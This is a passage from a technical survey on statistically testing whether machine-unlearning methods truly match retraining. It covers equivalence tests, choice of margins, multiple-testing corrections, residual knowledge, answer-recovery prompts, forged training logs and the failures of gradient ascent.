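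Here N is the number of training examples, k the number of deleted ones, λ the strength of the regularisation penalty and ν the minimum curvature of that penalty. C grows only as a power of log N, so the noise can shrink as the dataset grows, but deleting four times as many examples requires eight times as much noise. The proof covers regularised models with convex losses, such as logistic regression, but not neural networks. It also requires k to grow more slowly than the fourth root of N, which is about 32 for a million examples, for the accuracy loss to vanish.

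Their ε is the largest allowed value of μ, not the ε in (ε, δ)-unlearning. They define it through hypothesis testing because no single pair (ε, δ) describes Gaussian noise exactly. The same noise satisfies the guarantee for many pairs, with a larger ε allowing a smaller δ. Any one pair therefore loses information, while the trade-off function described earlier keeps all of it.

An earlier analysis of the same kind of model set δ to zero, which rules out Gaussian noise, and used a form of Laplace noise instead. In p dimensions, that noise has to be about √p times larger per weight to hide the same gap. The analysis concluded that at least two Newton steps were necessary, but one is enough with the Gaussian definition. In simulations with 500 to 5,000 weights, Pandey and colleagues measured the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' losses on new data. This difference fell roughly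 as 1/√p with Gaussian noise but hardly changed with Laplace noise.

The definition also makes it easy to calculate how much power a test can have under the guarantee. At ε = 0.75, the value in most of the paper's experiments, an adversary who sees one model and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate detects the deletion at most 19% of the time. A developer who can redraw the noise would need only about 28 unlearned models and 28 retrained ones to detect the largest gap the guarantee allows.

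Each deletion request produces another published model, so an outside observer, like the developer, can test several models. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) extends the Gaussian guarantee to the whole sequence of models. The squares of the μ values add up, so 25 releases with μ = 0.2 each are equivalent to a single test with μ = 1. The observer's power rises from about 7% for one release to 26% for all 25.

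Kuang and Xia compare two ways of adding the noise. If each release gets fresh, independent noise, the variance needed, relative to that for a single release, grows in proportion to the maximum number of deletions. A random walk, which keeps the previous noise and adds a small increment, avoids most of this increase. However, its noise largely cancels when consecutive releases are subtracted, so a tester has to examine the changes from one release to the next as well as each model separately.

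### Private learners pass without deleting anything

A differentially private learner needs no deletion step for a single record, because its training already hides that record. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) states that returning the original model unchanged satisfies the unlearning guarantee if and only if training with and without the forget set gives indistinguishable models.

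Such a model should therefore pass, but passing is no evidence that the developer did anything. Suppose a learner has ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. In the most revealing case this allows, some event has a probability of 52.5% for original models and 47.5% for retrained ones. An engineer would need about 1,570 models of each kind to detect that difference with 80% power. Kong and Alfeld prove a similar limit for generative models. If the learned density itself satisfies the privacy inequality, the density ratio after deleting one record never exceeds e^0.1, or 1.105. By the formula from the section on generative models, the LR statistic then needs at least 400 samples per batch to separate the original from the retrained model by two standard deviations.

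Heinzler and colleagues note that leaving the model alone has an advantage. An attacker who obtains the models from before and after a deletion can compare them and sometimes recover information about the deleted data. A developer who never publishes a second model doesn't create that opportunity.

But the protection weakens as the forget set grows. By a standard result that *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) restates, a learner that is (ε, δ)-private for one record is private for g records with parameters

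(gε, g·e^((g−1)ε)·δ)

If the guarantee for deleting one record has ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, deleting ten records gives ε = 1 and δ = 0.000025. Deleting 50 gives ε = 5 and δ = 0.007, which is a weak guarantee. For 100 records, δ exceeds 1, so the guarantee is meaningless.

A positive control shows whether a test can distinguish deletion from no deletion. Before testing the unlearned models, the tester compares the original models with retrained ones, using the same test and sample sizes. If the test rarely rejects the original models, either the forget set has little effect on what the test measures or the sample is too small to detect the effect. In both cases, a pass by the unlearned models isn't evidence that the deletion method worked.

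### Failing to reject doesn't show equality

Benchmarks often treat a non-significant result as success. *SALMUBench* (2026), which tests the removal of sensitive associations from models that link images and text, compares the unlearned model with a clean model that never saw the sensitive data. It describes a non-significant difference as ideal and as a sign that the unlearned model has converged to the clean one. However, using less data makes real differences harder to detect, so it could improve every method's results by this standard.

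Overlapping confidence intervals don't show equivalence either. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares several deletion procedures on the same 200 requests. The intervals for some of them overlap, but the paper notes that this establishes neither equivalence nor the absence of paired differences. One procedure could be slightly worse than another on every request, and their intervals would still overlap if the requests varied a lot in difficulty.

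In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the true difference between the unlearned and retrained models is at least M in either direction, where M is a margin the tester fixes in advance. Rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller than M, so the burden of proof is on the deletion method. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), uses one test to check whether the difference is above −M and another to check whether it is below M, each at the 5% level. The method passes only if both tests reject their null hypotheses, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −M and M.

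Suppose the average loss on a deleted record is 2.50 for retrained models and 2.45 for unlearned ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group, and the tester has set M = 0.10. If the observed averages stayed the same while the sample grew, the two kinds of test would give these results:

| Models per side | p-value, test of equality | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
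| 100 | 0.38 | −0.143 to 0.043 | Not shown |
| 400 | 0.08 | −0.097 to −0.003 | Shown |
| 900 | 0.008 | −0.081 to −0.019 | Shown |

The test of equality passes the method with 100 models, even though the data are compatible with a difference well beyond the margin, but rejects it with 900, when the difference is almost certainly smaller than the margin. A good enough method passes the equivalence test more easily with more data, as it should.

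If the true difference is zero, a power of 80% requires

n = 2 · (1.645 + 1.28)² / M²

with M in standard deviations. That is about 1,710 per side for M = 0.1 and 69 for M = 0.5, only slightly more than an ordinary test needs to detect a difference of the same size. But an approximate method's true difference usually isn't zero. If it is half the margin, the requirement rises to about 4,950 and 198.

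A failure to show equivalence is easily mistaken for evidence of a difference. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) used TOST with a margin of 0.1 to compare language models after unlearning with the same models before fine-tuning. One similarity score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, with a TOST p-value of about 0.54, and the paper reported that equivalence was "rejected", but TOST can't reject equivalence. A p-value near 0.5 means that the observed difference is almost exactly at the margin, so the true difference could be on either side of it. Another score fell only from 1.0 to 0.979, and the test didn't show equivalence there either.

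Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether it matters which weights a deletion method is allowed to change. They compared a carefully chosen set of weights with a random set and with no restriction, measuring how often an attacker with five examples could recognise the deleted class from the model's internal activations. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 93.2%, 93.9% and 93.6%, and TOST showed all three to be equivalent within five percentage points. All three were far above the 41.5% rate for retraining.

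On CIFAR-100, the average rate with the carefully chosen weights matched the rate after retraining to one decimal place, and the difference was not significant. A benchmark that treats a non-significant difference as success would have counted this as a perfect deletion. Habbati and colleagues warn against that reading because the attack works so poorly on CIFAR-100 that it barely distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. Their comparisons between sets of weights were also mostly inconclusive on this measure, since they had only ten classes and a standard deviation of about 13 points between classes. They estimate that about 40 classes would be enough to resolve these comparisons. If the paired differences also have a standard deviation of 13 points, the TOST formula gives about 58 classes, and 40 would give a power of only about 57%.

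### An equivalence test for the KS statistic

TOST compares averages. For the KS statistic, the tester can use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far a sample's staircase can be from the true cumulative curve. With probability at least 1 − α, the distance is nowhere more than

t = √( log(2/α) / (2n) )

If α = 0.025 for each of the two samples, the probability that both statements are true is at least 95%. The true D can then exceed the observed D by at most 2t. If the observed D plus 2t is below the margin, the tester has shown equivalence.

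| Observations per side | Upper limit on the true D if the observed D is 0 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.15 |
| 880 | 0.10 |

The first row matches the size of TOFU's smallest forget set, which has 40 questions. On that set, D between the original model, from which nothing had been deleted, and the retrained model was 0.45. Even a perfect score on those 40 questions couldn't rule out a difference that large.

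These figures are also optimistic, because the observed D is never zero in practice. Two samples of 880 from the same distribution typically have a D of about 0.04. To have an 80% chance of passing a perfect deletion with a margin of 0.1, the tester needs about 2,000 observations per side. The DKW limit is somewhat conservative, and a method tailored to the data might need fewer observations, but 40 would still be too few.

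The calculation doesn't require the two samples to be independent of each other, so it still holds when both models answer the same questions. But the observations within each sample must be independent, and those from 20 questions about one author are not.

### Justifying a margin

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, and any unlearning method passes if the margin is large enough. There is no formula for choosing the margin, but the choice can be justified in four ways, not all of them common.

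Habbati and colleagues set their margin at five points because single runs on CIFAR-10 varied by three to four points between seeds, and they argue that smaller differences can't be distinguished from noise. That is true for single runs, but their averages over ten classes varied by less than one point between seeds, so they could have detected a much smaller difference. A margin based on noise also rewards unstable training, since a developer whose models vary more gets a wider margin.

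The tester can set the margin as a share of the distance between original and retrained models. In the earlier example, original models misclassified a deleted photograph in 10% of runs and retrained models in 50%. A tenth of that distance is four percentage points, and testing with that margin takes about 2,700 models of each kind. Approximately unlearned models within this margin have lost at least 90% of the deleted data's effect. Setting the margin this way also protects against the private-learner problem, because if the deleted data had no measurable effect, the margin shrinks to zero and the tester has to report that.

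If a developer claims (ε, 0)-unlearning, the probability of any event can differ between the unlearned and retrained models by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.24 for ε = 0.5. The same limit applies to D for any number computed from the models. A D above the limit refutes the claim, but a smaller one doesn't confirm it, as with the MMD limit in the previous section.

**Acceptable ways to retrain.** Very small margins are risky because tests by Ribero and colleagues could distinguish retrained models that differed only in batch size or training length. If the developer could legitimately have retrained with either recipe, a margin smaller than the difference between them would make the test reject a model that never saw the deleted data. But if that difference is larger than the effect of the deleted data, no margin can both accept these models and detect that effect,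 so the tester needs a more specific measurement.

The second approach seems the most defensible for deletion, and the fourth can be used to check whether it is feasible. Whichever approach testers use, they have to fix the margin before testing the unlearned models. Reporting the confidence interval as well lets readers who disagree with the margin apply their own.

### Testing many examples

A forget set usually contains many records, and a tester may want a result for each. If the deletion is perfect and the tester checks 500 images at the 5% level, about 25 will fail by chance.

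The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms below 5%. With 500 images, each test needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less. The cut-off rises from 1.96 to 3.89 standard errors, and detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes 179 models per side instead of 63. A permutation test also needs at least 9,999 shuffles to reach a p-value that low.

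The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the rejections. The tester sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05·k/500, and rejects the k smallest. If the 40th smallest p-value is 0.004 and no larger one meets its limit, the tester reports 40 images as incompletely deleted and expects no more than about two of them to be mistakes.

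The standard proof assumes that the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. This may not hold here, because tests on different images use the same trained models. The tester can avoid the assumption by randomly shuffling the "unlearned" and "retrained" labels among whole models, recomputing the statistic for every image after each shuffle and recording the largest. An image fails if its real statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima. Like Bonferroni, this method controls the chance of any false alarm, but it loses less power when the statistics for different images are positively correlated.

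*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in language-model agents, preregisters its tests and applies Benjamini-Hochberg separately to the forget-set and retain-set tests because they address different questions. Each test compares the system with and without the intervention on 200 queries with three seeds each, giving 600 pairs. *K-Bench* reports more than 95% power to detect a 30% relative reduction, assuming a correlation of 0.7 within pairs. However, the power depends on how common the outcome is without the intervention. By the usual approximation, it is close to 100% if the rate falls from 50% to 35%, but only about 60% if it falls from 5% to 3.5%. The calculation also treats the same query under three seeds as three independent pairs. If those results had a correlation of 0.5, the 600 pairs would carry about as much information as 300 independent pairs.

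All of these corrections make rejection harder, so they favour the developer when the null hypothesis is that deletion worked. Adding irrelevant examples to the list also makes a real trace of the deleted data easier to miss.

An equivalence test, by contrast, needs no correction for multiple images if the claim is that all 500 are within the margin. Each image can be tested at the ordinary 5% level, because a false claim is accepted only if the test errs on an image outside the margin. However, requiring every image to pass lowers the test's power. For a method that is perfect on all 500 images to have an 80% chance of passing, each test must pass about 99.96% of the time. With a margin of half a standard deviation, that takes about 215 models per side, compared with 69 for a single image.

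## When the test result misjudges the deletion

A tester can set a sensible margin, train enough models and compute every p-value correctly, and still draw the wrong conclusion about a deletion. The unlearned and retrained models may match on the tested outputs but differ on others. A low score on the deleted data may reflect damage to the model rather than forgetting, and some deletion methods can't match retraining at all.

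### Slightly altered copies of the deleted images

Hsu and colleagues looked for traces of deleted images in the model's response to slightly altered copies of them. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version with five classes and 1,000 training images. They deleted half of the images in one class, which was 2,000 images from the full dataset and 100 from the reduced one. Two deletion methods had error rates on the unaltered forget set close to those of retrained models. A correction based on a linear approximation of the network had an error rate of 7.0% with the reduced dataset, compared with 8.3% after retraining. Noisy gradient descent, which trains on the retain set and adds noise to every step, had an error rate of 10.7% with the full dataset, compared with 9.5% after retraining.

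They then made 100 copies of each deleted image, added faint random noise to each copy, and gave the same copies to both models. Their measure, residual knowledge, is the ratio

(share of copies the unlearned model classifies correctly) / (share the retrained model classifies correctly)

If the unlearned model gets 90 copies right and the retrained model gets 60 right, the ratio is 1.5. The table gives the share of deleted images with a ratio above 1. A noise level of 0.031 is about 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale.

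| Noise level | Linear approximation, reduced data | Noisy gradient descent, full data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.006 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.013 | 11% | 9% |
| 0.019 | 26% | 9% |
| 0.031 | 48% | 7% |

Without noise, all 100 copies are identical, so each model gets either all of them right or none. The ratio can then only be 0, 1 or undefined, so the zeros in the first row aren't evidence that the models agreed.

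The other rows need a second retrained model as a control, to show how much of the 48% is due to the deleted data. Hsu and colleagues compare the retrained model with itself, which makes its ratio exactly 1, so the percentages include ordinary variation between seeds. Suppose two models retrained with different seeds each get either 80 or 50 copies of an image right, independently and with equal probability. A quarter of the images would have a ratio of 1.6, and the average ratio would be 1.06, even though neither model trained on those images.

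They also prove that disagreement near a deleted image is unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions. However, the proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which is already a lot of disagreement. They propose training the model to stop recognising the noisy copies. This keeps the average ratio near 1 at low noise and pushes it below 1 at higher noise. They consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable, but a two-sided test could still detect this difference from retraining.

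A tester can fairly add noisy copies to the test, because a perfectly unlearned model would give the same results on them as a retrained model, apart from random variation.

Training the unlearned model on the forget set again, as Dorna and colleagues did, can also reveal a trace of the deleted data. On the full CIFAR-10 data, one method combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The resulting model was within three percentage points of a retrained model, averaged over four accuracy measures, but it relearned the forget set in one pass, whereas a retrained model needed about 17.

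### Answers recovered from models that passed

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, used hostile prompts to try to recover deleted answers from models with high forget quality. They worked with Llama 3.2 3B and TOFU's smallest forget set. They included AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers and was not in the other TOFU comparisons above.

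| Method | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| None (before unlearning) | – | 87.5% |

Three methods had a forget quality above 0.91, yet their recovery rates were only 12 to 15 percentage points below the rate before unlearning. RMU had the highest recovery rate and the lowest forget quality, but the difference in forget quality is tiny, because with 40 questions, p-values of 0.765 and 0.919 correspond to KS statistics of 6/40 and 5/40. A test on so few questions also can't rule out a large difference, as the previous section explained.

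The recovery rates are also uncertain. An automated judge labeled whether each response revealed the answer, and its labels matched a human's in seven of ten cases. In two of the other three, it labeled a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. The recovery rates ranged from 45% to 95% depending on the method and the type of prompt.

A more basic problem is that the comparison uses the model before unlearning, although a retrained model would be a more useful reference. In Gupta and colleagues' main example, the SimNPO model correctly gives the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as Kuwait City, but a model that had never seen the author could guess that from the name. If a retrained model also produced 70% of the answers under the same prompts and judge, the high forget quality would be roughly right, but if it produced only 20%, the forget quality would be badly misleading.

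*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises the same problem for attacks in general. When an attack recovers information, the model may have failed to forget it, or the evaluation may have supplied it. Conclusions may also depend on the task format, such as multiple choice or free answers. Giving the same prompts to a retrained model addresses much of this problem, because both models then receive any information the prompts supply.

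### Why a model can't prove how it was made

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that comparing models is the wrong way to verify a deletion, because the same weights can arise with or without the deleted data. In each training step, the developer averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the weights accordingly. Suppose a batch contains a deleted record with a gradient of 3 and a retained record with a gradient of −1, so the average is 1. Two retained records with gradients of 0.5 and 1.5 would produce the same step. A developer can replace the first batch with the second in the training log and so document a way to reach the same weights without the deleted record.

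Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and found replacement batches that nearly reproduce the original steps for standard models and datasets. A developer could therefore leave the model untouched and claim to have unlearned the data. They conclude that neither the final weights nor a log of the training steps can prove a deletion. An outsider can audit only the claim that the developer ran a particular algorithm.

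For a single model, this is correct. In the earlier photograph example, 50% of retrained models and 10% of original models misclassify the deleted photograph. If a provider delivers a model that misclassifies it, that model could be either retrained or original.

A distributional test, however, measures the influence of the deleted data over many runs, whatever procedure the developer used. Suppose a developer keeps every original model that misclassifies the photograph (10% of runs) and five-ninths of those that classify it correctly (50% of runs), then replaces the remaining 40% with models that misclassify it. The resulting models misclassify the photograph in half of all runs, as retrained models do, so the deletion is exact on this photograph even though the developer left 60% of the models unchanged. Ginart and colleagues' rounding algorithm for k-means works similarly, since it retrains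 only when the deleted point would have made a difference. Unchanged weights are therefore compatible with a proper deletion, as long as they occur as often as retraining would produce them.

Thudi and colleagues extend their argument to distributions. By choosing how often to use each replacement batch, a developer could in principle reproduce the whole distribution of original models from the retain set. But the retrained models in a distributional test come from a fixed training algorithm that draws batches at random, and hand-picking the batches would make it a different algorithm.

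The remaining objection is that a tester who compares hundreds of models has to trust that they came from the procedure the provider actually uses. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees about models, but someone still has to verify that the provider ran the certified algorithm. Tests based on outputs also assume that the outputs really came from the model, and Xue and colleagues warn that providers can deceive the verifier.

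It is less clear how serious forged training logs are in practice. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors in forged steps with the small numerical differences from repeating a genuine step. The errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier could detect the forgeries by repeating the steps. The researchers suspect that finding an exact forgery from valid data may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models. However, Thudi and colleagues prove that near-perfect forgeries become almost certain to exist as batches grow without limit, provided both datasets come from the same distribution. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) also considers forgers who take replacement data from outside the original dataset.

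*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic alternative that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it ran a computation without revealing the data. It includes defences against two published forging methods. Such a proof complements a statistical test, because a provider can correctly run an algorithm that removes very little of the deleted data's influence.

### Methods that can't match every training history

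The tests in this field use retraining as the standard, but some unlearning methods can't meet it even in principle. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* examines local methods, such as gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. It shows that a single local method can't bring models whose training stages came in different orders to the same retrained target.

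The proof is for gradient ascent on linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end with different weights. Gradient ascent then magnifies the difference. In the simplest case, a model has one weight w, and the forget set is one example with input 1 and target 0, so the loss is w². With a step size of 0.05, each ascent step multiplies w by 1.1. If two models start unlearning at 1.00 and 1.01, they are about 1.17 apart after 50 steps.

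By then, both weights are above 117, so neither model would be useful. The theorem guarantees divergence only after enough steps, and a developer would normally stop much earlier. The theorem also assumes that both models have the same retrained target. If retraining repeated the stages in their original order, the two models might have different targets, and a difference between them would not prove that either had missed its target.

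The paper's language-model experiments largely avoid these two objections. They used five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned in stages on four datasets: general instructions, the TOFU authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests, which were the forget set. Only the refusals' position in the training order changed, so removing them always leaves the other three datasets in the same order. The table shows how far the average log-probability of a refusal fell after one pass of gradient ascent.

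| Model | Forget set first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the model had learned the forget set last, so chance differences between seeds are an unlikely explanation. The loss of accuracy on a mathematics benchmark also varied with training order, by more than 20 percentage points for some models. Four models that behave this differently can't all be close to the same retrained model, although the experiments don't measure that distance.

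The training order also affected what the models forgot. In a smaller experiment, a model learned two wordings of each unsafe answer and then unlearned one. Only the targeted wording became less likely for four of six training orders, while both did for the other two. A test that scores only the targeted wording would miss this difference. Forget quality similarly depends on the choice of reference answers.

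These findings mean that a test result for a local method may not carry over to a model with a different training history. In TOFU, for example, the forget set is part of the last training stage, whereas a deployed model may go through several more stages before anyone requests deletion. The findings don't apply to methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training, or rely on certified procedures with more access to the model or data.

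### Why low accuracy on deleted data isn't success

Gradient ascent has another problem, even when training has a single stage. Its objective improves whenever the loss on deleted examples rises, but a retrained model can still do well on them, as the Harry Potter example showed.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, make this precise for forget sets chosen at random. To a retrained model, such a forget set is just another sample of unseen data. If it has n examples, the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on it differs from its accuracy on the test distribution by ε or more is at most

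2 · exp(−2nε²)

For 1,000 deleted examples and a difference of five percentage points, this is about 1.3%. If retrained models are 93% accurate on test data, an unlearned model with 40% accuracy on a random forget set has almost certainly moved away from the retrained models.

Low accuracy on the deleted images can be misleading, as experiments by Hsu and colleagues on the full CIFAR-10 data show. The retrained model misclassified 9.5% of the deleted images, compared with 61% for gradient ascent and 66% for selective synaptic dampening. A tester who took a high error rate as success would rank these two methods first, although on average they were the furthest from retraining. Such errors could also reveal which images were deleted, because the model does much worse on them than on other images it never saw.

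In some cases, gradient ascent moves a model away from the retrained one from the very first step. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show this for a form of logistic regression. Suppose a feature occurs in 90 of 900 retained examples and 5 of 100 deleted ones, always with the same label and never with another feature. The weight w on the feature then satisfies w·e^w = s/λ, where λ is the strength of the regularisation penalty and s is the feature's share of the training data. If the developer combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set, s becomes the difference between the two shares. With λ = 0.01, the weights are as follows:

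| Model | s | w |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95/1,000 = 0.095 | 1.71 |
| Retrained | 90/900 = 0.100 | 1.75 |
| Descent and ascent | 0.100 − 0.050 = 0.050 | 1.33 |

Deleting the 100 examples makes the feature slightly more common, so the retrained weight is a little higher than the original. Ascent pushes the weight down because it penalises the model for fitting the five deleted examples that have the feature. The final weight is about 13 times as far from the retrained one as the original weight was. Stopping early would only reduce this error, and leaving the model unchanged would have been better.

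This reversal occurs when the feature is no more common in the forget set than in the retain set. If the feature is more common in the forget set, ascent starts in the right direction, but in this model it eventually overshoots. The problem is therefore most likely when the deleted data resemble the retained data, as they do in a random forget set.

Further training on the retain set doesn't always repair the damage. In a small non-linear example, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues delete two of four identical points. Gradient ascent on the deleted pair cancels the effect of the two retained points, and the model settles on a boundary that misclassifies both. Further training on the retained points can leave the model stuck there, although retraining without the deleted pair would have found a better boundary.

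They also compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones, using KLoM. Gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, mostly either changed the model very little or ruined it. When they deleted only ten random images, some runs looked successful, but a developer would have had to know the right learning rate and stopping point in advance.

### Whether to keep retraining as the standard

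*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* suggests that developers either use the retain set or give up retraining as the target and judge unlearning by a wider range of practical effects. The second option makes sense when a retrained model isn't what the developer wants. For instance, if the aim is to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions, a retrained model could still work them out from the retained data. The retrained distribution also depends on the training recipe, so kernel tests can reject models that were never trained on the deleted data.

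Retraining is still the better standard for deleting personal data. The person has asked for the model to be as if the data had never been used, and retraining shows what that model would be. Without a retrained model, a tester can't know what accuracy to expect on the deleted images or how many deleted answers a model could guess. The tester also can't compute residual knowledge, because its denominator comes from a retrained model.

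The impossibility result also covers only one class of methods. If gradient ascent can't reach the target, a developer can use the retain set, a certified method or sharding instead. Replacing the standard with several practical measures would make it easier for a bad deletion to pass, because a model can satisfy one measure and fail another. Xue and colleagues note that providers could then report only the favourable results.

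Wider measures are still useful if the tester also applies each one to retrained models. The table lists follow-up checks for the most common symptoms.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|
| The models match on the forget set, but the unlearned model recognises more noisy copies | The test used only unaltered inputs | Test noisy copies, and compare two retrained models as a control |
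| Forget quality is high, but prompts recover deleted answers | The test scored a few fixed answers, or the answers are easy to guess | Give the same prompts to a retrained model |
| The unlearned model relearns the forget set much faster than a retrained one | Unlearning suppressed the outputs but left information in the weights | Compare relearning speed over several seeds |
| Accuracy on the forget set is far below the retrained model's | Unlearning damaged the model | Compare with retrained models or, for a random forget set, with test accuracy |
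| The unlearned model is further from retraining than the original was | The deleted and retained data share features | Report the original model's distance too, and try a method without ascent |
| A method passes on one original model and fails on another | Training order or seed | Repeat the test with the training stages used in deployment |
| The test also rejects retrained models | Differences in the training recipe | Compare with every recipe the developer could have used |
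| The original model passes too | Too few observations, or little influence to remove | Increase the sample size, or try a more sensitive statistic |
| The provider supplies one model and no access to training | A single model can't prove how it was made | Audit the deletion procedure itself |
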